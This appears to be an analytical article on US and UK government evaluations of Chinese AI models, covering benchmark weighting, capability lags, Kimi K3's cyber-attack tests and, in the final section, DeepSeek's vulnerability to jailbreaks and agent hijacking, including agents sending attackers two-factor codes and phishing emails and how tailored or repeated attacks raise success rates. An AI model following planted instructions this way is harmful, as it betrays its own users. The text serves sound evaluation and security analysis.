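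### Where V4 Pro fell behind

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
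| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | none |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks it trails by at most seven points, and the two models tie on one mathematics contest. The "eight months" figure therefore averages near-equality in mathematics with a wide gap elsewhere.

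Mathematics receives a fifth of the weight but adds little to the gap, partly because the contests are too easy for these models. All four solved at least 90% of the problems, so their scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Opus 4.6 is harder to describe with a single capability score. It sits 199 points above V4 Pro, so the one-parameter model gives it better odds on every task. Yet V4 Pro did better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. The margins are only one to five points, so luck may explain some of them, but four exceptions out of nine is a lot. The models may well have several partly separate abilities, in which case any single score is a compromise that depends on the weights. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader concern that AI benchmark data often depart from the usual conditions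 for IRT. One difference is that a school exam may have thousands of test-takers, whereas CAISI had 35 models, many from the same few companies.

CAISI marks V4 Pro's 32% cybersecurity score as "imputed from a subset of samples via IRT", which means that it estimated the score for the whole benchmark from the model's results on some of the 285 challenges. The natural way to do this is to estimate the model's ability from the tasks it attempted, then add up its predicted chances of solving the others, whose difficulty is known from other models' results. This works well if the estimate is of V4 Pro's ability at cybersecurity. If CAISI used an ability estimated from all domains, V4 Pro's good mathematics results would have raised its cybersecurity score. CAISI published neither the size of the subset nor the details of the estimate. This is the only cybersecurity benchmark in the table, so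 a fifth of the table's total weight depends on an estimated score.

### What other weights would do

The table below illustrates how much the weights matter, using simple averages of the published percentages. These averages are not a refit of CAISI's model, which nobody outside CAISI can do without the task-by-task results, and they can't be converted into months. Every row except the second gives equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

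| What counts | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five domains | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 20.0 |
| All nine benchmarks, weighted equally | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 14.4 |
| Without cybersecurity | 86.1 | 76.9 | 70.8 | 15.3 |
| Without mathematics | 79.3 | 65.0 | 54.8 | 24.5 |
| Without PortBench | 83.4 | 72.6 | 66.1 | 17.3 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 13.4 |
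| Natural sciences and mathematics only | 92.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 | 3.8 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 in every row, so no reasonable reweighting puts it in the lead. The size of the gap depends much more on the choice of tasks and weights, and V4 Pro overtakes Opus 4.6 when only science and mathematics are counted. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 together account for 14.4 points of the 20-point gap in the first row, because each is the only benchmark in its domain and so counts three times as much as a mathematics contest.

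Weighting domains equally still involves a choice, because each benchmark's influence depends on how the evaluator draws the boundaries between domains. If CAISI had grouped ARC-AGI-2 and the mathematics contests under "reasoning", ARC-AGI-2 would have lost most of its influence. A body concerned with national security has good reason to give cybersecurity a fifth of the weight or more, but a university choosing a model for its physics students doesn't, and would do better to ignore the total and read the rows for science and mathematics.

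CAISI said in May that it planned to release a more detailed account of its method "in the near future", but it doesn't appear to have done so. The closest thing it has published is NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation that tests related methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. NIST AI 800-3 covers how to estimate accuracy and its uncertainty, but it doesn't explain the lag. One open question is how CAISI entered PortBench, which gives partial credit, into a statistical model that allows only success or failure.

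### DeepSeek's own figures

CAISI contrasted its result with DeepSeek's, which it said showed V4 Pro to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models then about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks and estimates that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

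The main comparison in DeepSeek's report has 22 rows, and V4 Pro comes first in only three, two in competitive programming and one in mathematics. Opus 4.6 has a score in 21 of the rows. V4 Pro scores higher in eight of these and lower in 13, though three of the 13 gaps are 0.3 points or less. These results support CAISI's description of the two models as roughly equal. DeepSeek reported its losses, but it also chose the rows, which include programming contests and questions about China that CAISI's suite lacks. Even on the questions about China, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than V4 Pro.

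DeepSeek also ran an internal evaluation of agents, in which V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, released about seven and five months earlier, respectively. These results put V4 Pro's lag much closer to CAISI's estimate than to the two months suggested by the public benchmarks.

The two organisations overlap on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark on which CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. The tasks are public, so the change from a near-tie to a five-point gap must come from how each organisation ran them, or from chance. DeepSeek used its own scaffolding and allowed up to 500 steps, whereas CAISI used its common scaffold and capped weighted tokens. CAISI's 74% at V4 Pro's maximum reasoning level is close to the 73.6%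 DeepSeek got with reasoning off. CAISI's token cap could explain this if it cut long runs short, but CAISI did not publish how many runs hit the limit.

### Tuning to public tests, or a suite that suits American models

CAISI stressed that its suite included non-public benchmarks, so one possible explanation for its results is that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to public ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* favored this explanation but described a less charitable one, in which American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese government evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

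CAISI labels two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, as held out, meaning that their tasks are kept from the public so that models can't have trained on them. Press coverage that also treats CTF-Archive-Diamond as private is mistaken. CAISI assembled that benchmark from challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University, and doesn't count it as held out.

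The tuning explanation has some support from outside government. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. V4 Pro fits this pattern in software engineering, where it trails Opus 4.6 by much more on the private benchmark than on the public one.

The results for GPT-5.4 mini complicate that comparison. If tuning had inflated V4 Pro's public score, V4 Pro should have dropped relative to other models on PortBench. But it led GPT-5.4 mini by one point on SWE-bench Verified and by three on PortBench. Both models fell far behind the leaders on PortBench, as you would expect if PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. OpenAI may also have tuned its small model to public tests, so this doesn't rule out tuning by DeepSeek, but it does mean that a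 drop on a private benchmark isn't enough to show tuning.

The largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges are public. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests in CAISI's suite, though DeepSeek reported none of the four. This counts against the explanation that V4 Pro lags on CTF-Archive-Diamond because developers tune to the benchmarks they advertise and DeepSeek didn't report that one. CAISI's chart of benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report obscures these wins by showing only the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. CAISI had committed to the full suite beforehand, but that commitment didn't cover which benchmarks to show in the chart.

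Public tasks can inflate American models' scores too. CAISI searched transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer online and one where OpenAI's o3 did. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528.

The suspicion that CAISI relied on tests nobody else can run applies fully only to PortBench, and dropping PortBench from the illustration reduces V4 Pro's gap from 20 points to 17.3. ARC-AGI-2, which was made by a private organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, raises a smaller concern. CAISI explains that "semi-private" tasks may have reached a limited number of third parties. Evaluators usually test closed models through the developer's servers, so American companies have had more opportunity to receive such tasks than DeepSeek, whose model CAISI ran on its own cloud processors. There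 is no evidence that any company took advantage of this.

A suite can also favor one side through its choice of subjects, even when nothing about it is secret. CAISI included cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro is weak, and left out competitive programming, where it is strong. Psychometricians test for part of this problem with differential item functioning, which checks whether one group does worse on a question than another group of equal overall ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied it to a safety benchmark to compare closed models with open-weight ones. The same check on CAISI's data would show which tasks are unusually hard for Chinese models. The safety study compared developers only when each had at least eight models, and the notes on CAISI's chart list exactly eight Chinese models, so the data may be barely sufficient. Because the check measures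 overall ability with the same suite, it would not detect a bias toward American strengths that was equal across all the tasks.

Neither explanation alone fits the evidence very well. V4 Pro seems weaker at long agentic tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, including on tests the US government didn't write, and CAISI's weights make those weaknesses count heavily in the total.

### Other estimates of the gap

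The best outside check comes from Epoch AI, which has no government role in these comparisons and bases its index largely on public benchmarks. In its September 2026 data, V4 Pro scores 149.2, GPT-5.4 mini 149.3, GPT-5 150.0, Opus 4.6 155.0 and GPT-5.5 158.7. Epoch AI thus places V4 Pro beside the same two American models as CAISI did, without using PortBench or CAISI's weights. This is strong evidence that CAISI's choice of tasks did not create the lag.

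Epoch's headline estimates of the gap in months still differ, mainly because they measure different things. Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. They compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and their data had no index score for V4 Pro. They also used a generous rule that counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader was significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

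Another analysis by Epoch AI, which compares the two countries directly, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Its data end in December 2025, before V4 Pro was released. Here Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point, and measured the lag as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese one.

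Applying these different rules to the same September 2026 scores shows how much the counting matters.

| How to count V4 Pro's lag at its release | Months |
|---|---|
| Since Epoch's frontier trend line reached V4 Pro's score | 9.3 |
| Since the last day when no American model had a higher score | 8.6 |
| Since the last day when the leading American model was within one point | 6.6 |

The last figure is shorter because GPT-5, which is within a point of V4 Pro, remained the leader until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. GPT-5 Pro is 1.05 points above V4 Pro. If it had been 0.05 points closer, it would have counted as equal and the lag would have fallen to 5.2 months. Epoch's 90% interval for V4 Pro is nearly four points wide, so a 0.05-point difference is not meaningful. CAISI's "about 8 months" is within the range of these results, but it is better read as between five and eleven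 months.

Shortly before CAISI published its report, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This doesn't contradict a lag of eight months, since one figure measures performance and the other measures time. When a test is nearly too easy for the leading models, months of progress can raise scores by only a few percentage points. On the mathematics contests in CAISI's evaluation, for example, V4 Pro is two points behind GPT-5.5 on average.

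Artificial Analysis also ranks models with an index, but it has published its results for DeepSeek's newer models as scores rather than months. In September 2026 it gave DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 40 points, ahead of the August version of V4 Pro, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Converting that score into a lag would require knowing when an American model first reached 40. DeepSeek's results for V4.1 Flash again differed from other people's. Its benchmarks put the model ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but early third-party results showed good value for money without a clear lead in capability, as Franzen reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

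CAISI's figure describes the April 2026 version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek upgraded the model in August, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026). The new version scored six points higher on Epoch's index, but the frontier had also advanced, and V4 Pro's lag behind the trend line went from 9.3 months to 7.9. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was only about five months behind by the same measure, so even a correct figure for DeepSeek's best model can be a poor guide to how far behind China is.

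## The joint UK and US test of Kimi K3 and the choice of comparison models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, because the model seemed to rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's index puts it only about five months behind the frontier. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. Their main finding was that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". That is accurate for the models the two offices chose as a baseline, but the same results look quite different against other baselines.

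### Two tests in a week

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 rivals American models at programming or mathematics. The two offices had good reasons to call it preliminary. Moonshot was not due to publish the weights until July 27, so the evaluators couldn't yet download the model as CAISI had done with V4 Pro. They ran only a selection of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they didn't describe. They also used CAISI's IRT method to place Kimi K3 on a chart of cyber capability over time. Its position is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' positions are based on several, so its confidence interval is wider.

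That benchmark is ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, along with the developers' fix for it. Software then checks which of 16 capability flags the model captures (Lee and Brumley, 2026, *ExploitBench*). The lowest flags only require the model to run the flawed code. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which would let an attacker run any code on the target. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures.

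UK AISI built the second test, "The Last Ones", as a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. The table uses the unrounded ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
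|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% (average) | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the highest level | 20 of 41 (average) | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best public models | 1 of 10 | not reported |

On both scales, some steps are harder than others. Almost every model captures the two easiest ExploitBench flags, because the fix reveals where the flaw is, so a score of about 12% is close to the minimum. TechInformed points out that the later steps of the network attack need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 is therefore well short of half the work, although The Decoder described Kimi K3 as getting halfway.

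### An unnamed average

UK AISI and CAISI didn't name the "most cyber-capable U.S. models", say how many there were, or explain the omission. Shen (2026) pointed out the missing names in the South China Morning Post article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Both offices had named their reference models in other work that month. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, released six days earlier, gave separate scores for three American models.

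Those scores show how much the choice of comparison model matters. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 36 percentage points behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 19 behind GPT-5.5, 17 behind Opus 4.8 and 24 behind the average of the three. An evaluator could defend any of these comparisons, but the largest gap is more than twice the smallest.

The unnamed group probably included newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The unnamed models reached the highest level on an average of 20 tasks, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had the two highest ExploitBench scores in the GLM-5.2 report, averaged about ten. In Lee and Brumley's main set-up, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 18 of the 41 tasks and GPT-5.5 on none. Later leaderboard results, reported by The Decoder, gave them 21 and two.

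The evaluators also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that a provider runs around its model. This makes sense for measuring maximum ability, since a blocked request would otherwise count as a failure. But the 76.2% figure is then for a configuration that ordinary customers can't get. The offices disclosed this clearly, though a headline about "leading US models" leaves it out.

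### Why the scores rose within two weeks

CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2, finished on July 8, gives different ExploitBench scores from the joint assessment. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24.4% in the joint assessment. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance alone wouldn't usually produce a three-point rise, and the evaluators probably changed something about the runs or the scoring. The American figures rose far more. Mythos Preview, the best model in the earlier report, scored 57.2%, while the unnamed group of American models in the joint assessment averaged 76.2%.

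Newer models may explain part of that rise, but probably not most of it. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a post on the security company Penligent's blog, quotes OpenAI's comparison table, which gives 78% for Mythos 5, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer Mythos model scores only about four points higher than the older one in that table, while Mythos Preview scores 17 points higher there than in CAISI's report.

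The most likely cause is the rule for combining repeated runs of a task. Evaluators can average the runs, or they can credit the model with every flag it reached in any run. Lee and Brumley use the second rule for their headline results, taking the best of three runs. On the tasks where Mythos Preview reached the highest level, it typically did so in two runs out of three. Averaging would give it two-thirds of the credit for that flag, while the best-of-three rule gives it full credit. A model that never reaches the flag gets no credit under either rule, so taking the best of several runs can widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

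The published figures fit this explanation. According to Anthropic, the ExploitBench leaderboard reports the mean number of flags captured across all trials. By that measure, Mythos Preview captured 9.90 of 16 flags, or 62%, fairly close to CAISI's 57%. OpenAI's higher figures come from five runs per model, according to a footnote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), but the footnote doesn't explain how the runs were combined.

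Automatic "nudges", messages that urge a model to keep going or to submit what it has, are another possible cause. CAISI turned them on for the GLM-5.2 report. Lee and Brumley found that nudges raised the number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 reached the middle of their five tiers from 13 to 22, but lowered the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8.

UK AISI and CAISI didn't publish the number of runs in the Kimi K3 test, how they combined them, or whether nudges were on. Until they publish these details, outsiders can't tell whether the difference between the 44-point gap and scores from the earlier report reflects progress by American developers.

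### Which comparison answers which question

The "leading US models" are a good baseline for judging which country's developers have built the most capable system, but someone deciding how worried to be about Kimi K3's release needs a different baseline.

| Baseline | Result for Kimi K3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models with filters off | 44 points and 11.5 steps behind | Who has the greatest ability? |
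| GLM-5.2 | 8 points and 6 steps ahead | What do these weights add to what anyone can already download? |
| US models as the public gets them | not measured | Which model would an attacker choose? |
| The simulated network | completed once in ten attempts | Can the model carry out an attack by itself? |
| Earlier closed models | about level with Opus 4.6 on the network attack | How long do defenders have to prepare? |

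Comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 shows what the release changed, because GLM-5.2 was previously the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. Kimi K3 performed clearly better. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, supports this finding with different tests and a self-hosted copy of the model. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and GLM-5.2 had solved none. However, Kimi K3 produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest suite, which consists of open-ended research tasks on real software, and Irregular judged that the best closed models still had a clear advantage.

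An attacker choosing a tool cares about which models are available. In late June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert* on GLM-5.2, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to a small group of trusted partners and planned to open it more widely within weeks. Public versions have filters that may stop an attack however capable the model is, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint test. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the public versions of much more capable models. UK AISI and CAISI didn't publish scores for the filtered versions, so the size of the filters' effect is unknown.

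Kimi K3's failure to reach the highest ExploitBench level also looks less unusual when compared with models that were commercially available in the spring. Lee and Brumley tested eight of them in May through their developers' public interfaces, and none reached that level in the main set-up. GPT-5.5 reached it on one task when run with OpenAI's own coding software.

These rankings matter little to a company with a poorly protected network, which is no safer from Kimi K3 if an American model would have succeeded more often. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders or defensive software and contained a deliberate route for the attack, and the test did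 not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

One success in ten attempts also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with the usual 95% interval running from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 90% chance in 22. The test didn't allow for a real defender, who might notice the early failures and fix the weakness. Neither office has published a performance threshold for calling a model dangerous, so readers have to decide whether one in ten is alarming.

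News reports could therefore give opposite accounts of the results and still be accurate. Shen reported that Kimi K3 trails far behind its American rivals, while TechInformed opened with the completed attack. Moonshot later responded to the general concern about hacking, saying in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

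### Counting the gap in months

Earlier in July, UK AISI had published its own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. The study treats the gap as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone, without the safeguards. Its main finding was that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025.

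The method resembles the one CAISI used for V4 Pro. UK AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then found the closed model with the most similar average success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. UK AISI chose these 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could include older models. The matches stayed the same when it ran the full suite with a limit of 50 million tokens.

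GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were about four months older, at all four difficulty levels. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, though, so the test could easily have missed a difference there. Easy tasks can also hide a gap, as Epoch AI found with benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum. Much of Mythos Preview's lead appeared only on harder tests such as ExploitBench.

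UK AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. That match depends on a judgment about what counts as similar. In *Import AI 465*, Clark read the same results as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. Matching V4 Pro with GPT-5 instead would increase the lag from five months to eight and a half. CAISI had matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 on its wider suite, so part of the apparent disagreement between the two offices may come from whether they chose the stronger or the weaker model as the match.

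The upper end of the range comes from the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, although the headline range of four to seven months covers both models. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because it has few such simulations.

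The claim that the gap is narrowing is less well supported than the 2026 figures. The 2025 range of six to ten months comes from internal tests that UK AISI hasn't published in detail, the two ranges overlap, and the newer one covers only two open-weight models. UK AISI acknowledged that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also warned that the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

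Another possible objection is that UK AISI compared models at equal numbers of tokens, although attackers have budgets in money. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs. Extra attempts help little if V4 Pro always gets stuck at the same step, but they matter a lot for a model like Kimi K3 that sometimes finishes.

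Kimi K3 looks less far behind when its lag is measured in months than when it is compared with the July leaders. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the network attack and Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to a summary of UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's 17 steps put it just above Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it about three months later. Kimi K3 hasn't reached the highest ExploitBench level, so its lag there can't be calculated yet. UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same 70 tasks once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such study as of late October.

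### What a second government added

The reported reactions show little suspicion of the joint assessment. Shen introduced it in a Hong Kong newspaper as British and American government research and treated it as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese models. A former US diplomat writing in Just Security praised the two governments for publishing results within days and said the British institute was widely considered the most capable body of its kind. These writers accepted the findings, but not necessarily because Britain was involved. The diplomat mainly praised the speed and the cooperation, and there is no American-only version of the test to compare reactions with.

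The evidence does not justify The Decoder's suggestion that Kimi K3's weak cyber scores support a White House adviser's accusation that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would learn little about hacking. That could explain the gap, but so could the simpler explanation that exploit development is hard and almost every model was poor at it until the spring.

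UK AISI brings some independence because the White House's instruction to examine Chinese models does not bind it, and because it had published its own results on open-weight models. But the joint assessment is a single set of tests, so it can't show whether a separate team would get the same scores. A reader in Beijing who distrusts the US government may not trust the UK much more, since the two countries are close allies.

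Agreement between separate tests is better evidence. CAISI concluded from its own cyber benchmarks that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same with its 70 narrow tasks. Irregular, which has also worked with UK AISI, ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models, as the joint assessment did. The order of the models therefore looks reliable, but the size of the American lead is much less certain. Publishing the names and individual scores of the American models would support the estimate of that lead more than a second government's endorsement would.

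## Security and safeguards in the tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

The Kimi K3 assessment was mainly about the model's hacking ability, but CAISI and UK AISI also noted that its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits. CAISI had examined such weaknesses in more detail in two earlier evaluations. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones. In July 2026 it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and called the results "mixed".

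An attacker who hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads usually harms the agent's own user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. A company choosing an assistant to handle its mail should therefore care most about hijacking, while a government worried about criminals should care more about which requests a model will answer.

Developers can train refusals into a model (model-level safeguards) or run filters around it (system-level safeguards). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but not the provider's filters.

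### What "12 times" means

NIST reported that when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. For hijacking, NIST's announcement gave only a ratio: agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models. NIST called R1-0528 the most secure DeepSeek model in both tests, so both comparisons used DeepSeek's best result.

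The twelvefold hijacking ratio could come from rates of about 94% and 8%, or from rates of 6% and 0.5%. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions 94% of the time is close to useless for handling email, while one that follows them 6% of the time might be acceptable with some supervision. The ratio shows only that the American average was no higher than about 8%, since 12 times anything larger would exceed 100%.

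Press accounts of CAISI's full report give some of the underlying rates. Ticong reported how often agents tried to send an attacker the user's two-factor codes, the one-time codes that protect a login. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the phishing figures.

| Test | DeepSeek model | American models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
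| Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% (reference models) | 86 points | 12 |
| Sending two-factor codes to an attacker | 37% (R1) | 4% | 33 points | 9 |
| Sending phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | 48 points | undefined |

The rows cover three different DeepSeek models, so readers can't reconstruct the "12 times" figure from them. But they show that the gap in hijacking was large in absolute terms, at least for R1 and V3.1.

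The difference between the two rates is usually more practical than the ratio. If an agent faces 100 attacks like those in the second row, a user can expect about 33 more attempts to leak codes with R1 than with an American model. The ratio is more useful to someone who doesn't know how strong or frequent the attacks will be, but it becomes unstable when one rate is close to zero. In the third row, one failure by the American model in 100 attempts would have produced a ratio of 48, and two would have produced a ratio of 24. The difference would have fallen only from 48 percentage points to 47 and then 46.

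Sample size therefore matters much more for the ratio than for the difference. NIST's announcement doesn't include the number of scenarios or requests. Even with only 30 requests, chance could hardly explain an 86-point gap. But if the 4% in the second row came from four failures in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the American rate would run from about 1% to 10%. With R1's rate held at 37%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 34.

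The words "on average" add another uncertainty. If one model fails 48% of the time on one task and 30% on another, while its rival fails 2% and 10% of the time, the ratios are 24 and 3, which average 13.5. Averaging the failure rates first gives 39% against 6%, a ratio of 6.5. NIST doesn't say in its announcement which method it used to calculate the 12.

### How hard the attacker tries

Any hijacking rate also depends on the attacks in the test, and CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows by how much. CAISI attacked agents based on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting hijacking. It counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

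The strongest existing attack on the model succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then developed new attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the staff hadn't used during development. A test with only the older attacks would have understated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. This tends to shrink ratios between models, because the more vulnerable model's rate soon nears 100% and has little room to rise. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates in the table's second row, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed against R1, and the chance against the American models would be 64%. The ratio would fall from 9 to less than 2. The 64% is probably too high, because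 CAISI's results suggest that some attacks fail every time. But an attacker who can send 25 emails as easily as one is a bigger threat to the "secure" models than the single-attempt rates indicate.

The 57% average also covered tasks that varied widely in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommended reporting each task separately for this reason, but the "12 times" figure combines them.

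### Which American models

NIST's announcement doesn't specify which of the four American models were in each comparison. It refers to "frontier" models for hijacking and "reference" models for jailbreaking. This may mean that the hijacking comparison left out the smaller GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, or the difference in wording may be accidental.

All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a later public competition suggests that this helped the American side. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable of 13 models, and in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had notably lower rates than the rest, including DeepSeek V3.1, which was still harder to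 hijack than Google's model.

CAISI contributed to that study. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attackers beat all 13 models at least once and that the models "differed sharply". It also repeats the 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than "leading" American ones. That description is fair if "leading" means the models that resist hijacking best, but it would mislead a buyer who took it to mean that any well-known American model is safer than DeepSeek's.

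### Hartford's objections

Hartford, the developer who disputed CAISI's cost finding, called the whole evaluation a political "hit piece". He makes uncensored models himself and discloses this interest. Three of his objections concern the comparisons.

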